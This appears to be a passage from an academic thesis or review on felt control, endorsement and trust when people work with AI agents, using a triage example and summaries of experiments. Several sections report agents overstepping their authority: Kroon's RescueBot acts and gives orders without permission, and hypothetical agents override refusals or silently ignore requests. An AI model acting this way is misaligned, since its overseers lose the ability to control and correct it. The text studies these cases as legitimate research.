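Zhang's questionnaire came closer to measuring felt control than the TNO scale, because one of its five statements was about feeling in control of the system. The other four were about having an overview, feeling responsible for the victims, being comfortable with the decisions and whether the robot's choices matched what the person had thought. These four overlap with several of the TNO conditions, and the reported average combines all five statements. The thesis also had no group whose instructions took effect immediately, so it can't show how much the delay reduced people's sense of control.

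Participants gave some reasons for the result. Four said they had missed part of the information, partly because the robot moved quickly. Six felt they weren't involved enough, and one complained that "all I could do was to observe the robot's actions". Unlike the professionals interviewed at TNO, some participants felt that ranking the priorities gave them control. One explained that the robot's rescues had followed the ranking and turned out as hoped.

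About three quarters of the participants who saw explanations expected them to help with setting priorities next time. Helping people word their next instruction may be the main use of an explanation when the effects come late. But participants could not change their ranking once the rescue had begun, so they had no chance to use what they had learned.

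## Endorsing the agent's suggestions

A person can understand why the agent recommends something without endorsing it. Endorsement also differs from compliance, which is doing what the agent suggests, and from passive acceptance, which is letting the agent's decision stand without judging it.

Suppose the agent recommends the ward for a man with pneumonia, and the emergency doctor clicks "ward". She may think he belongs there. She may disagree but want to avoid the report the hospital requires whenever she overrules the agent. Or she may have clicked without looking. She endorses the recommendation only in the first case. She can also endorse it without complying, for example if she agrees about the ward but a senior colleague orders intensive care.

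The doctor can endorse a placement and still reject the agent's reason for it. If the agent chose the ward because the man is unmarried, she may find the reason outrageous but still think the placement is correct. The TNO claim is about endorsing suggestions, so it concerns the placement, not the reason.

### Four combinations

Suppose the agent recommends the ward for a 70-year-old woman:

| | The doctor endorses the recommendation | The doctor does not endorse it |
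|---|---|---|
| She understands it | She knows the agent is saving the last intensive care bed for someone sicker, and she would do the same. | She knows the agent took off points for age, and she thinks age should not count. |
| She does not understand it | She had already chosen the ward herself, but has no idea how the agent arrived at it. | She can't see why the agent chose the ward, and she thinks the woman needs intensive care. |

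The TNO claim predicts that the doctor's sense of control is strongest in the top left case, but it doesn't rank the other three. If she endorses the recommendation without understanding it, she gets the placement she wants but can't predict the next one. If she understands the recommendation but rejects it, and can overrule the agent, she may feel that she is running the unit, as if she were correcting a junior colleague.

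People can also reject good suggestions because they don't understand them. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), people worked on sliding-block puzzles with help from software that always calculated the shortest solution from the current position. Several users thought its moves were random or pointless, and one suspected that it chose wrong moves on purpose.

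### Why agreement might make people feel in control

A suggestion that matches what the doctor is already inclined to do makes her choice easier, and that ease may strengthen her sense of agency. Chambon and colleagues describe an experiment by Wenke, Fleming and Haggard (2010) that tested this idea. People pressed a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow on a screen. Just before that arrow appeared, another arrow pointing in the same or the opposite direction flashed up too briefly for them to notice. After each key press, a coloured circle appeared, and its colour depended on whether the press had matched the hidden arrow. At the end of each block, people rated how much control they had felt over each colour, and they gave higher ratings to the colours that followed a match.

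The matching arrows also made people faster, and doing well could itself have made them feel in control. Chambon and Haggard tested this by changing the timing so that matching arrows slowed people down and caused more errors. People still felt more control after a match, which suggests that the ease of choosing affects the sense of control separately from performance.

Chambon and colleagues call this an illusion of control, because people's key presses influenced the colours equally with either kind of hidden arrow. They add that the illusion may usually be a good guide, because in everyday life people who find it easy to choose an action often do know what will happen next.

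An agent that agrees with the doctor might make her choices easier in the same way. But the participants in the experiment didn't see the arrows, so they couldn't endorse them. The experiment shows what happens when a cue matches a person's action but the person hasn't judged the cue to be right.

### Suggestions that people can see

An AI recommendation is normally visible, and this may reverse the effect. Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *You should read this!*, compared hidden and visible cues in two experiments with 20 students each. Damen's thesis reports these experiments alongside *Agency under Obedience*, a chapter on following commands. The students pressed a left or right button, whichever they liked, and heard a tone. Before each press, the word "left" or "right" appeared for about 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, or for 200 milliseconds, long enough to read.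 The researchers told the students that the computer might also produce tones, although it never did. After each tone, the students rated from 0 to 100 how far they had caused it:

| Cue | Experiment | Press matched the cue | Press went against the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 1 | 69.8 | 65.1 |
| Hidden | 2 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Visible | 1 | 63.9 | 70.1 |
| Visible | 2 | 64.6 | 67.6 |

The hidden words had the same effect as Wenke's arrows. With visible words, students felt less responsible for the tone when they had followed the word. The last difference in the table is borderline (p = 0.05). Damen and colleagues suggest that people who know they may have followed an outside cue feel they chose less freely.

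Commands have a similar effect even when they leave the choice open. In one experiment in *Agency under Obedience*, 29 students heard a voice say "left" or "right", which they had to obey, or "press", which let them pick either button, or they heard nothing. They rated their part in causing the tone at 56.3 after "left" or "right", 57.6 after "press" and 60.8 after silence. Both kinds of command lowered the ratings significantly compared with silence, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The thesis concludes that a command lowers the sense of agency whether or not it removes a choice. With only 29 students, though, the experiment could have missed a small additional effect of losing the choice.

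Another experiment in the chapter more closely resembles an agent recommending what the person is already doing. People held down a mouse button to inflate an on-screen balloon until it popped, and were told to ignore the voices in their headphones. They judged that the balloon had taken 4.11 seconds to pop when the voice said "press", compared with 3.93 seconds when it said "stop". If intentional binding holds, the longer estimate means that people had a weaker sense of agency when the voice said "press", though Kong's doubts about this measure apply here too.

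Salatino's military experiment fits these results, since cadets and officers felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI advised them. But visible cues don't always weaken people's sense of control. In an experiment reported in *Time for Action*, participants gave higher agency ratings when visible arrows pointed towards the correct response than when they pointed away from it. Each trial in that task had a correct answer, and the arrows made it easier or harder to give. Damen's students were making a free choice with no correct answer, so a word that told them what to do could only interfere.

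This difference may matter in the emergency unit. A recommendation that matches the doctor's choice might help her act quickly and feel sure of herself when a patient clearly needs intensive care and a bed is free. If two patients have equal claims to the last bed, it might leave her wondering whether she made the decision at all. No experiment described here compares the two situations.

Information about outcomes may also affect people differently from advice about actions. Linser (2006) found that people overestimated their control over an event when a brief cue previewed it just before they acted, whether or not they consciously saw the cue. Perhaps an agent could support the doctor's sense of control better by showing her what is likely to happen under each option than by telling her which one to choose. But the preview in Linser's experiment created an illusion of control, so a stronger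 feeling of control would not prove that the doctor had gained any control.

### A device that moves first

*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) tested whether people feel they did an action they intended when a machine carries it out slightly before they would have. Twelve people had to tap a target as soon as it appeared on a touchscreen, while wearing electrodes that could make their ring finger bend. On each of 50 trials, the device moved the finger at a random moment, from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after. People then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

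When the device acted at almost the same moment as the target appeared, the average rating was 1.25. When it acted about 300 milliseconds later, close to people's normal reaction time, the average was 6.81. Between these extremes, the rating depended on how far ahead of the person the device acted. Taps up to 80 milliseconds before the person's usual reaction averaged 5.13, while taps about 160 milliseconds before it averaged 1.89.

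Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings of the whole group. If g is the number of milliseconds gained and A is felt agency, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curve is:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

It gives about 0.79 with no gain, 0.49 with a gain of 80 milliseconds, and 0.20 with a gain of 160. So the average of 5.13 covers a range in which the feeling of agency was already fading, and about half of it had gone by 80 milliseconds. The researchers chose 80 milliseconds as an equal compromise between speed and felt agency.

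In a second experiment, 12 new people tapped under four conditions, with ten taps in each. In the first, they tried to tap and the device moved their finger 160 milliseconds after the target appeared. In the second, the device moved their finger after the same delay, but the researchers had asked them to relax. In the third, they tapped by themselves and felt only a tingle. In the fourth, the device moved their finger as soon as the target appeared.

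People who relaxed gave an average rating of 1.1, and people who tapped by themselves gave 6.4. When people tried to tap and the device helped at 160 milliseconds, their ratings fell between these two and differed significantly from both. The device therefore did the same thing at the same moment in two conditions, but the tap felt like the person's own only if they had intended it. (The researchers had set the timing for someone who takes 280 milliseconds to react. The new participants averaged 229 in practice, so the device was probably less than 80 milliseconds ahead of most of them.)

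This is better evidence than the hidden arrows that a machine's action can feel like a person's own when it matches their intention. Some of the difference may have come from the instructions, since people who have just agreed to relax know that they are not the ones tapping. Participants were also told to tap the target, so they did not have to judge whether tapping was right. Kasahara and colleagues deliberately removed any choice from the task because people tend to rationalise choices after making them. A doctor who endorses a placement, by contrast, has weighed it against others, and she usually has seconds or minutes to notice that the agent suggested it first.

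### Help on the user's own terms

A designer might try to get people to endorse an agent's suggestions by letting them adjust what it does. In the puzzle study by Luo and colleagues, people slid cars around a small grid to clear a path for a red car. They started each puzzle with $3, lost one cent per second and paid five cents for every move the AI made. Of the 66 participants, 22 had no AI. Another 22 could press a button for help at any time and choose how many moves the AI made. The remaining 22 decided before each puzzle how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Both groups with an AI could stop it while it was moving.

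In written answers, people in both groups said they valued being able to control the help. The button group liked choosing how many moves to request, and the timer group liked choosing when the AI would step in. Luo and colleagues conclude that the groups experienced similar levels of control. They base this on their reading of the open-ended answers rather than a direct comparison of ratings, so the groups' experience of control could have differed in ways people didn't mention.

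The timer group also rated the AI as more helpful, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 4.1. The difference was not significant at first (p = 0.097), but it was once the researchers controlled for how often people had received help (p = 0.028).

People with the timer had given up deciding at each moment whether to call for help, and apparently did not miss it much. Unlike the health professionals with TNO's autonomous agent, they could stop the AI or keep it from starting by selecting a car. Instructions given in advance may therefore support people's sense of control better when they can still intervene.

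The study doesn't show that adjusting help makes people accept more of it. In puzzles where the AI helped at all, it made an average of 24 moves for the button group and 21 for the timer group, and the difference was not significant. More importantly, both groups could adjust the help, so researchers would need a third group that received the same help but couldn't choose its timing or amount. They would also need to distinguish endorsing the arrangement from endorsing the moves. One person in the timer group, for example, liked choosing the intervals but thought the AI was wasting moves.

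### Accepting more suggestions

Knowing how an agent works can make people accept its suggestions more often. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) asked 80 people to place food and a generator in a city after a storm. Two AI agents each suggested a location for one of these items. Both agents summarised the same information about flooding and no-go areas. For half the participants the two summaries always matched, and for the other half they conflicted. In each half, the researchers told 20 people about the agents' inconsistencies and how these affected the maps, but did not tell the other 20.

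The people who had this information, which the researchers call a team model, accepted significantly more suggestions, both when the agents' summaries matched (p < 0.001) and when they conflicted (p < 0.05). They also decided faster and consulted fewer maps. When the summaries conflicted, these people also reported less mental effort.

However, the people given the information did not make better decisions. When the summaries conflicted, those without it scored higher on average (p < 0.01). Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the uninformed group noticed the inconsistency and became more vigilant. The informed group may have started with an "illusion of understanding", though its scores improved significantly over the 12 tasks.

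The researchers also measured how often people were right to accept or reject a suggestion, and found no difference between those with and without the information. They conclude that the information increased acceptance without causing blind compliance. This is doubtful because each agent was right only half the time. Suppose someone receives 12 suggestions, six of them good, and accepts four good ones and two bad ones. She has judged eight correctly, because she also rejected four bad ones. If she then learns about the agent and accepts five good ones and three bad ones, she has still judged eight correctly. When acceptance rises and the number of correct judgements stays the same, the extra acceptances include as many bad suggestions as good ones.

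It is also unclear whether people endorsed the suggestions they accepted. The researchers counted a suggestion as accepted if the person's final placement agreed with it, so someone who had studied every map and reached the same answer counted the same as someone who hadn't looked at any. They didn't ask people how much control they felt they had. The conflict in this experiment was between two agents, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a person disagrees with an agent.

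### An agent that always agrees

Suppose that for every patient, the agent proposes the placement the doctor would have chosen. She clicks "agree" two hundred times, without knowing that the agent would have gone ahead even if she had clicked "refuse".

Like the doctor whose button for reversing placements didn't work, she endorses every placement and may feel in control even though she can't change any of them. The other 199 patients would have ended up in the same beds if she had left after the first.

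Kasahara's device treated people's fingers in much the same way. It would have made someone tap even if they had changed their mind at the last moment. In *myo action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to such devices, asking "what if the user decided not to hit?" Their own device senses the user's intention from muscle activity and speeds up the movement the user wants to make.

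One could reply that the doctor does have control, because control means that the system tracks her reasons, whether or not she can veto each decision. This reply uses Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, but applies it to the reasons of the person at the screen. On this view, an agent that always does what she would choose gives her more control than one that ignores her values but lets her cancel its mistakes one at a time.

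The reply depends on why the agent agrees with her. One agent might follow a fixed hospital rule that happens to match her views, while another might work out its proposals from what she values. She couldn't tell them apart over two hundred patients. But suppose she then reads new research and comes to believe that very frail patients do badly in intensive care. The agent that works from her values would now propose the ward for them, and the agent with the fixed rule would carry on as before. Only the agent that works from her values was tracking her reasons, and the other had matched her views by luck.

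Even the agent that works from her values stops tracking her reasons if it goes ahead after she refuses. For example, it might propose intensive care for an old man, as she would have done, but then he tells her that he doesn't want a ventilator, so she clicks "refuse". She now has a reason that the agent doesn't have. An agent that tracked her reasons would treat her refusal as evidence that it had missed something.

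The doctor might not trust her own judgement towards the end of a fourteen-hour shift, and might have told the agent that morning to ignore her refusals unless a colleague confirms them. An agent that then ignores an unconfirmed refusal is an exception, because it is following her more considered reasons. So the reply is right that people can have control without a veto over every decision, but it doesn't show that the doctor has control over an agent that overrides refusals she would want to count.

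The example also doesn't show that endorsement usually produces a false feeling of control, only that it could. Damen's students felt less agency when they followed a visible word, so two hundred correct proposals might make the doctor feel unnecessary. She might feel more in control if the agent placed the patients silently and she found afterwards that she agreed, though her power would be the same either way. She could find out how much power she has by occasionally refusing a proposal when either placement would be safe, and seeing what the agent does.

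### When the advice comes first

So far, the doctor had her own view and the agent's proposal matched it. She may instead see the proposal before she has made up her mind, and come to think it is right because it was already there. She then sincerely endorses the placement, but the proposal has shaped her reasons for doing so.

In their first experiment, Damen and colleagues told students to choose freely between two buttons and not let the words naming them be a distraction. The students still pressed the button named by a visible word 64% of the time, significantly more often than chance. In the second experiment, the figure was 51%, no more than chance. Choosing between two meaningless buttons is unlike choosing a bed for a patient, but the health professionals in the TNO interviews also said that conflicting advice often led them to change their decision.

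People may not notice where an idea came from. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley in which a participant and a secret collaborator of the researchers moved a cursor together over pictures of objects. The participant heard the names of some of the objects and believed they were random distractions. Participants who heard an object's name just before the collaborator stopped the cursor on it tended to rate the stop as partly their own intention. But the task was ambiguous. Even when the collaborator let participants make the stop, they rated their intention at only 56 out of 100.

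Together with Damen's results, this suggests that an outside cue strengthens the feeling of agency when people don't recognise it as an influence and weakens it when they do. A doctor who studies a recommendation knows that it may have influenced her. If the recommendation has just been in the corner of her screen since the patient arrived, she may later remember the idea as her own.

Feeling in control could also lead people to endorse an agent's suggestions. A doctor who feels in charge of the unit may judge its decisions more generously because she regards them as her own. So if a survey finds that people who endorse an agent's advice also feel more in control, the result doesn't show which causes the other.

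An experiment could separate these explanations. The doctor would record her own choice before seeing the agent's advice for half of the patients, and would see the advice first for the other half. If she agreed with the agent on 60 out of 100 patients when she chose first, and on 85 out of 100 similar patients when she saw the advice first, roughly 25 of those 85 agreements would be due to the order.

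To test whether agreement affects how much control a participant feels, the researchers would use only patients for whom she had already recorded a choice. For each patient, they would randomly show her advice from the agent that matched her choice, advice that contradicted it, or no advice, and she would always make the final decision. They would then ask how far she had directed what happened to the patient and, separately, whether she thought the advice was right. They would need the patients without advice because matching advice might make her feel more in control than contradictory advice does, but less in control than no advice does.

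## When the agent departs from what the person thinks they instructed

An agent that gives the emergency doctor no advice can still contradict her by doing something she believes she told it not to do. According to the TNO account, this weakens her feeling of control even if she is wrong about what she told it.

### Four kinds of deviation

Suppose the doctor looks up from a patient and finds that the agent has placed someone where she didn't expect. At least four things could have happened:

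1. Disobedience: she told the agent to keep the last intensive care bed empty until she had chosen a patient for it, and the agent filled it.
2. Literal compliance: she told the agent to send stable patients home. It sent home a man whose readings were stable but who lives alone and can't stand up. She had meant patients who could manage at home.
3. Unforeseen effects: she told the agent to give priority to parents, health workers and people under 60, and she meant it. She didn't foresee that a severely ill woman who is none of these would go to the ward.
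4. Misremembering: she remembers giving priority to people under 60. In fact she answered that morning that age should not count, and the agent has ignored age ever since.

She may feel the same loss of control in all four cases, but only the disobedient agent failed to follow her instructions. The other three did what she told them, so she can still direct them. She needs to word her instructions more clearly for the literal agent, preview the consequences for the agent whose rules surprised her, and reread her own answers if she has misremembered them. None of these would help with a disobedient agent, which she may have to supervise more closely or stop using.

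Literal compliance and unforeseen effects are easy to confuse. If a colleague had asked the doctor before her shift whether a man who can't stand up should go home alone, she would have said no at once. She would have agreed that parents should have priority, and changed her mind only on seeing who lost a bed.

An agent can also disobey openly or silently. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. A person in another part of the building can't see what the robot sees, so they may doubt its integrity even if it has a good reason. But if the robot refuses openly, they at least know there is a disagreement. If it silently ignores a request, they may find out too late to act, or never find out and go on feeling in control.

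### A triage rule with unforeseen effects

The scoring rule in TNO's triage studies shows how an instruction can surprise the person who gave it. A patient gets from 1 point for mild symptoms to 3 for severe ones, plus or minus 0.25 for each characteristic the doctor wants to count, and needs at least 2.5 points for intensive care.

The 45-year-old father with average symptoms, for example, reached 2.5 because he had both traits the doctor favoured. If she states a preference on all four characteristics in the questionnaire (age, profession, gender and family situation), a patient with severe symptoms and none of the favoured traits scores 3 − (4 × 0.25) = 2.0 and goes to the ward.

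The scores below are calculated from the rule van der Waa and colleagues published. They don't describe patients shown in the experiment.

| Preferences the doctor states | Severe symptoms, no favoured trait | Average symptoms, every favoured trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00: intensive care | 2.00: ward |
| 1 | 2.75: intensive care | 2.25: ward |
| 2 | 2.50: intensive care | 2.50: intensive care |
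| 3 | 2.25: ward | 2.75: intensive care |
| 4 | 2.00: ward | 3.00: intensive care |

Each preference lowers the first patient's score by a quarter of a point and raises the second patient's by the same amount, so the gap between them shifts by half a point. Severe and average symptoms differ by one point, so two preferences cancel that difference. A third reverses the order of the two patients, even if the doctor thinks of it as a small adjustment.

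With two preferences, the patients tie. If only one intensive care bed is left, the agent in the divided-work design hands both patients to the doctor, but the autonomous agent gives the bed to whoever comes first, who could be the patient with average symptoms. The published rule also has no term for the number of free beds, so the severely ill patient in the bottom two rows would score too low for an intensive care bed even if all of them were empty. The doctor, who had answered the questions with a shortage in mind, might well think the agent was broken.

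Whether this is an unforeseen effect depends on what she had in mind. If she accepted the points without working out their consequences, she didn't foresee the effect. If she only wanted her preferences to settle ties between equally ill patients, the agent took her instructions literally and did something she didn't intend. The agent behaves the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it.

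Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that an agent could simulate how it would behave under an instruction before the person gives it. A doctor who saw the bottom rows of the table before her shift could withdraw a preference or ask for a different rule. The health professionals in their study had no such preview. They answered the questions only once, before the divided-work round, and the autonomous agent used the same answers in the next round. Some may have forgotten an answer by then, but the researchers didn't test what they remembered.

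### Comparing what happens with what one expected

When an agent deviates from what a person thinks they instructed, the person might feel less in control. Psychologists usually explain this with a prediction account, often called the comparator model, which Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard describe. In this model, the further an effect is from what the person predicted, the less they feel that they caused it.

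In the emergency unit, the doctor tells the agent to send patients with mild symptoms home, so she expects a man with a mild cough to leave. The agent gives him a bed. By this explanation, she would feel less as though she directed the result because it doesn't match her prediction. This would also explain why all four kinds of deviation can feel alike, since her prediction depends on what she believes she said.

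The explanation has several limits. It concerns people's own movements, and comparing an agent's behaviour with a remembered instruction may work differently.

Predicting the agent is also not enough to make a person feel in control of it. If the agent ignores everything the doctor tells it about age, she will learn within an hour to predict this perfectly, but she would hardly feel in control. She must also be comparing what the agent does with what she wants. Results from Kasahara's finger-moving device support this, because the same movement at the same moment felt like a person's own only when they had been trying to tap.

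A single action can match one expectation and violate another. In the dot-steering game that Pagliari and colleagues describe, the computer ignored players' wrong commands. This went against what players had just told it to do, but brought the dot closer to where they wanted it. When the game was very hard, players felt more agency with this help. So departing from an instruction doesn't always weaken a person's sense of agency, at least when the departure is silent and serves the person's goal.

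### Errors that people can predict

If prediction matters, people should cope better with an agent that always makes the same mistake than with one whose mistakes vary. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 30 people playing a game in which missiles fall towards cities. An agent aimed a crosshair at the missiles. The player could take over the aiming at any time, and only the player could fire.

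Two of the agents were fairly reliable and would hit about 70% of the missiles if they played alone. Two were unreliable and would hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent always missed in the same direction, for example above and to the right, and the other missed in random directions. People played three 90-second rounds with each agent and rated their trust after every round:

| Agent | Seconds per round the player aimed | Missiles destroyed | Trust (1 to 11) |
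|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, misses in one direction | 5.3 | 82% | 7.8 |
| Reliable, misses in random directions | 10.6 | 72% | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, misses in one direction | 24.2 | 60% | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, misses in random directions | 27.7 | 58% | 2.2 |
| No agent | 25.1 | 64% | – |

With the reliable agents, predictability significantly raised trust (p = 0.001) and halved the time people spent correcting the aim. With the unreliable agents, being able to predict a miss to the right, for example, made no difference to trust, although it slightly reduced the workload people reported.

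A player who has noticed that the crosshair always stops too high can push it down a little before firing. The predictable error therefore gives the player more actual control over the result, which probably helps explain why people hit more missiles with the predictable reliable agent than with the unpredictable one. But this makes the trust ratings harder to interpret. People may have trusted that agent more because they were hitting more missiles, not because they could predict it.

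Daronnat and colleagues did not ask how much control people felt. Players may have felt more in control with the predictable agent because its errors were easy to correct, or less in control because they did less of the aiming. The agents in the study erred by aiming badly, whereas the doctor's agent may be competent and still do something she didn't ask for.

### An agent that acts without approval

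*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), another master's thesis at Delft, studied an agent that oversteps its authority. Kroon asked 30 people to lead two robots in a simulated search for injured victims among 14 buildings. HelperBot followed orders, while RescueBot explored by itself but needed the leader's permission each time it enlisted HelperBot's help.

After about four minutes, RescueBot stopped asking. It announced that it would clear an obstacle or rescue a victim, and ordered HelperBot to assist. The leader could not prevent this. Kroon made the action useful to the mission so that people would object to the breach of authority and not to a moral wrong.

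RescueBot then tried to repair the damage by promising everyone that it would do better. With half of the people, it also gave up some authority. For example, it now recommended removing some stones and waited for a decision, instead of announcing that it would remove them. These leaders also got a button that stopped RescueBot from working with HelperBot.

| Average trust score | Before the breach | Just after it | At the end |
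|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust declined significantly over the mission and did not recover in either group. The change after the repair did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.15). With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but there is no sign in the averages that reducing the robot's authority helped. The button also gave people one more thing to manage, and Kroon suggests that it may have kept reminding them of what RescueBot had done.

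We can't tell how much of the decline the breach caused. Every leader experienced it, so there is no group to compare with whose robot kept asking for permission. The simulation also became much slower as the mission went on, and people complained about the robots' speed. The slowdown could have lowered trust by the end even without the breach.

Nine of the 15 people with the button used it to stop RescueBot from calling on HelperBot, and eight of those nine later lifted the ban at least once. Most of them seem to have wanted to decide when the robots could cooperate rather than ban cooperation permanently.

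Kroon didn't measure felt control with a scale, but he asked people how they had experienced the distribution of power in the team. One wrote that it felt "as if control could be taken from me at any time", because the robot might stop asking questions or go silent. Kroon looked at the records of people who had complained about silence and found some possible explanations. Some had overlooked a question from the robot, or had pressed the rescue button when they needed the one for removing an obstacle, so the robot was still waiting for their answer.

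Another leader had the opposite experience. RescueBot overstepped its authority by giving HelperBot an order without permission, yet this leader wrote that the robots "performed 100% on my decisions". The previous person may have felt they were losing control while the robot was waiting for instructions. People's sense of control evidently depends on the deviation they perceive, which may not be the one that occurred.

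### Explaining the unexpected

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent that departs from a plan can preserve trust by explaining why. In a virtual military mission, 82 people worked with a four-legged robot to reach a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. They first learned a route across a bridge and practised it with the robot. The researchers told them to follow the plan strictly because it had been coordinated with the pilot.

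In the real mission, the robot left the planned route. It told half of the people that the river had dried up and that it had found a faster way. It gave the others no explanation. At the end, half of each group learned that they had arrived two minutes early. The other half learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed.

People rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 before the turn, after it, before they knew the outcome and after they knew it. Their ratings fell when the robot turned silently but stayed stable when it explained the turn. The gap between the groups was 1.2 points just after the turn and still 0.8 at the end. The explanation did not increase the workload people reported.

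The robot that gave the explanation had also given regular updates throughout both missions, so people may have been responding to those too. But the updates alone don't seem to have made much difference, because there was no significant gap between the talking and the silent robot until the deviation.

The outcome mattered too. At the end, people whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than people whose mission failed. An explanation didn't significantly soften the effect of failure, and a silent robot that succeeded ended up with ratings similar to those of a robot that explained itself and failed. (The people who would later succeed already thought the robot was more benevolent before it left the route, so the outcome may not account for the entire gap.)

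People also disagreed about whether the robot had deviated at all. On average, they rated how closely it followed the plan at 3.8 out of 7 for the real mission, compared with 6.3 for the practice, and their ratings for the real mission varied widely. One possible reason is that the robot had both a route and a goal, which was to find the fastest safe way to the supplies. Leaving the route would seem like disobedience to someone who thought of the route as the instruction, but not to someone who thought the robot's job was to meet the goal.

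*Explanations and trust* (2023) reports a similar effect among 148 people who watched videos of a search robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. Their trust fell after the deviation. Explanations that attributed the change to something the robot had detected in its surroundings limited this fall most. People also held the robot more responsible afterwards, and the human less. This shift is relevant to felt control, but the participants were watching someone else's robot and had given it no instructions.

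The reason an agent gives for a failure also affects how much trust it regains. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a human or robotic partner led people through a virtual environment, where they ran into a hazard. The partner then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error repaired people's trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting a choice repaired only their trust in its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

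The second explanation helped less, presumably because it revealed priorities that people did not share. If people cared only about predicting the partner, it should have helped more, because they could learn from it that the partner puts speed before their safety and may do so again, whereas a failure to detect a threat could happen at any time. An explanation may reassure the doctor if the agent was pursuing her goals and had new information, but alarm her if it was pursuing different goals.

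A promise has a similar weakness. *Put Words into Action* found that trust did not recover after one. A promise also gives people a new expectation that the robot can violate, and *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that people trusted a robot less if it broke a promise than if it offered a general apology.

### When a deviation is welcome

One objection to the TNO condition is that people often want an agent to depart from its instructions. If the doctor assigns a man to the ward and a test result then shows that he is about to stop breathing, she would not want the agent to follow her order. Perhaps only unhelpful deviations lower people's sense of control.

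The experiments suggest that people most welcome a deviation when it serves their own goal, when they know the reason for it, and when they are struggling with the task themselves. People kept their trust in Kox's robot when it left the route and told them why. Some of Kroon's participants appreciated RescueBot's assertiveness because they had no experience of leading a rescue, and one thought that people don't need full control as long as the robots keep them informed. Players in the dot-steering game felt more agency when the computer ignored their mistakes.

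People may learn only afterwards whether a deviation helped. Kox's robot made the same turn for the same reason in every mission, but people whose mission failed trusted it less than those whose mission succeeded. An agent that departs from instructions whenever it expects a good result will sometimes be wrong, and its user may then judge the departure by the result. If there is time, the agent can avoid some of these problems by asking first.

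People can also welcome a deviation without feeling in control of it. The doctor may be grateful that the agent moved the man to intensive care and still feel that it took the decision from her. If the agent tells her about the test result and she can move him back, she may feel that it is working for her. But if it corrects ten of her placements in one shift, she may start to wonder whether she is needed, even if she agrees with every correction. Kox and Kroon each staged a single deviation, so their experiments can't show when people stop feeling grateful and start to doubt that they are needed.

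## How felt control relates to trust and to actual control

If a doctor is glad that the agent moved a man to intensive care against her order, she may trust it more but feel less in control of it. Van den Bosch and colleagues call trust and control distinct concepts but suggest that measuring trust could help explain experienced control. How much it could explain depends on what trust means.

### Two notions of trust

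The TNO paper quotes Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust. They define it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something important to the first party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

Trust in this sense can take the place of control. A doctor who goes home and leaves the agent in charge overnight can't monitor it or reverse its placements. If she is willing to do this because she expects the agent to treat her patients well, she trusts it. She could trust it just as much while sitting at the screen with a working button, but her trust would be harder to detect because she would risk little by letting the agent work.

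*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people always trust an AI to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A person trusts the AI to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. The AI is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and her trust is warranted only if this ability causes her trust. The doctor might trust the agent to keep the last bed free until she has chosen a patient, but not to judge how frail someone is.

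The two notions of trust overlap more than they differ, and Van den Bosch and colleagues do not distinguish between them. Both require vulnerability, and under either a person can trust an agent that will let her down. But a contract has to specify what the agent should do, so the doctor can check whether the agent did it. If the contract is her instruction, any breach is a deviation from what she instructed.

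A contract can also be about control itself. Jacovi and colleagues take their examples of useful contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include enabling human oversight. The doctor whose reversal button had failed without her knowledge was trusting such a contract. She couldn't test the button before every placement, so her feeling of control depended on trusting it. People who control an agent through software must trust the controls to some extent, even if they don't trust the agent at all.

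Knowing when an agent will keep its contract can give a person more control even if the agent itself doesn't improve. Suppose the agent places half of all patients correctly. If its mistakes seem random, the doctor has to check every patient. If she learns that it is nearly always right about adults and nearly always wrong about children, she can let it place the adults and place the children herself. Jacovi and colleagues make this argument about a credit-scoring model that is right more often for some groups of applicants than for others.

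Contracts may also explain why people can still trust an AI that gives bad advice. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Textor and colleagues in which people disagreed with an AI's unethical recommendation but still trusted it to some degree as a teammate. One suggested reason is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions over contradictory information. Another possibility is that people trusted the AI to be competent but had never trusted it to be ethical. In either case, a high trust rating doesn't show that someone endorses the AI's suggestions, so it can't replace a question about endorsement.

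### Which one causes the other

If people who trust an agent also feel more in control, there are at least three possible explanations, and an experimenter could test each by changing one thing:

| Possible explanation | What the experimenter changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Control raises trust | Adds a working veto to the same agent | Trust rises |
| Trust raises felt control | Shows people an accurate record of the agent's good work, but leaves their powers alone | Felt control rises |
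| Reliability raises both | Makes the agent more accurate, but leaves people's powers alone | Both rise, even if neither affects the other |

All three could be true at once. None of the studies described here ran all three tests, but some results bear on each.

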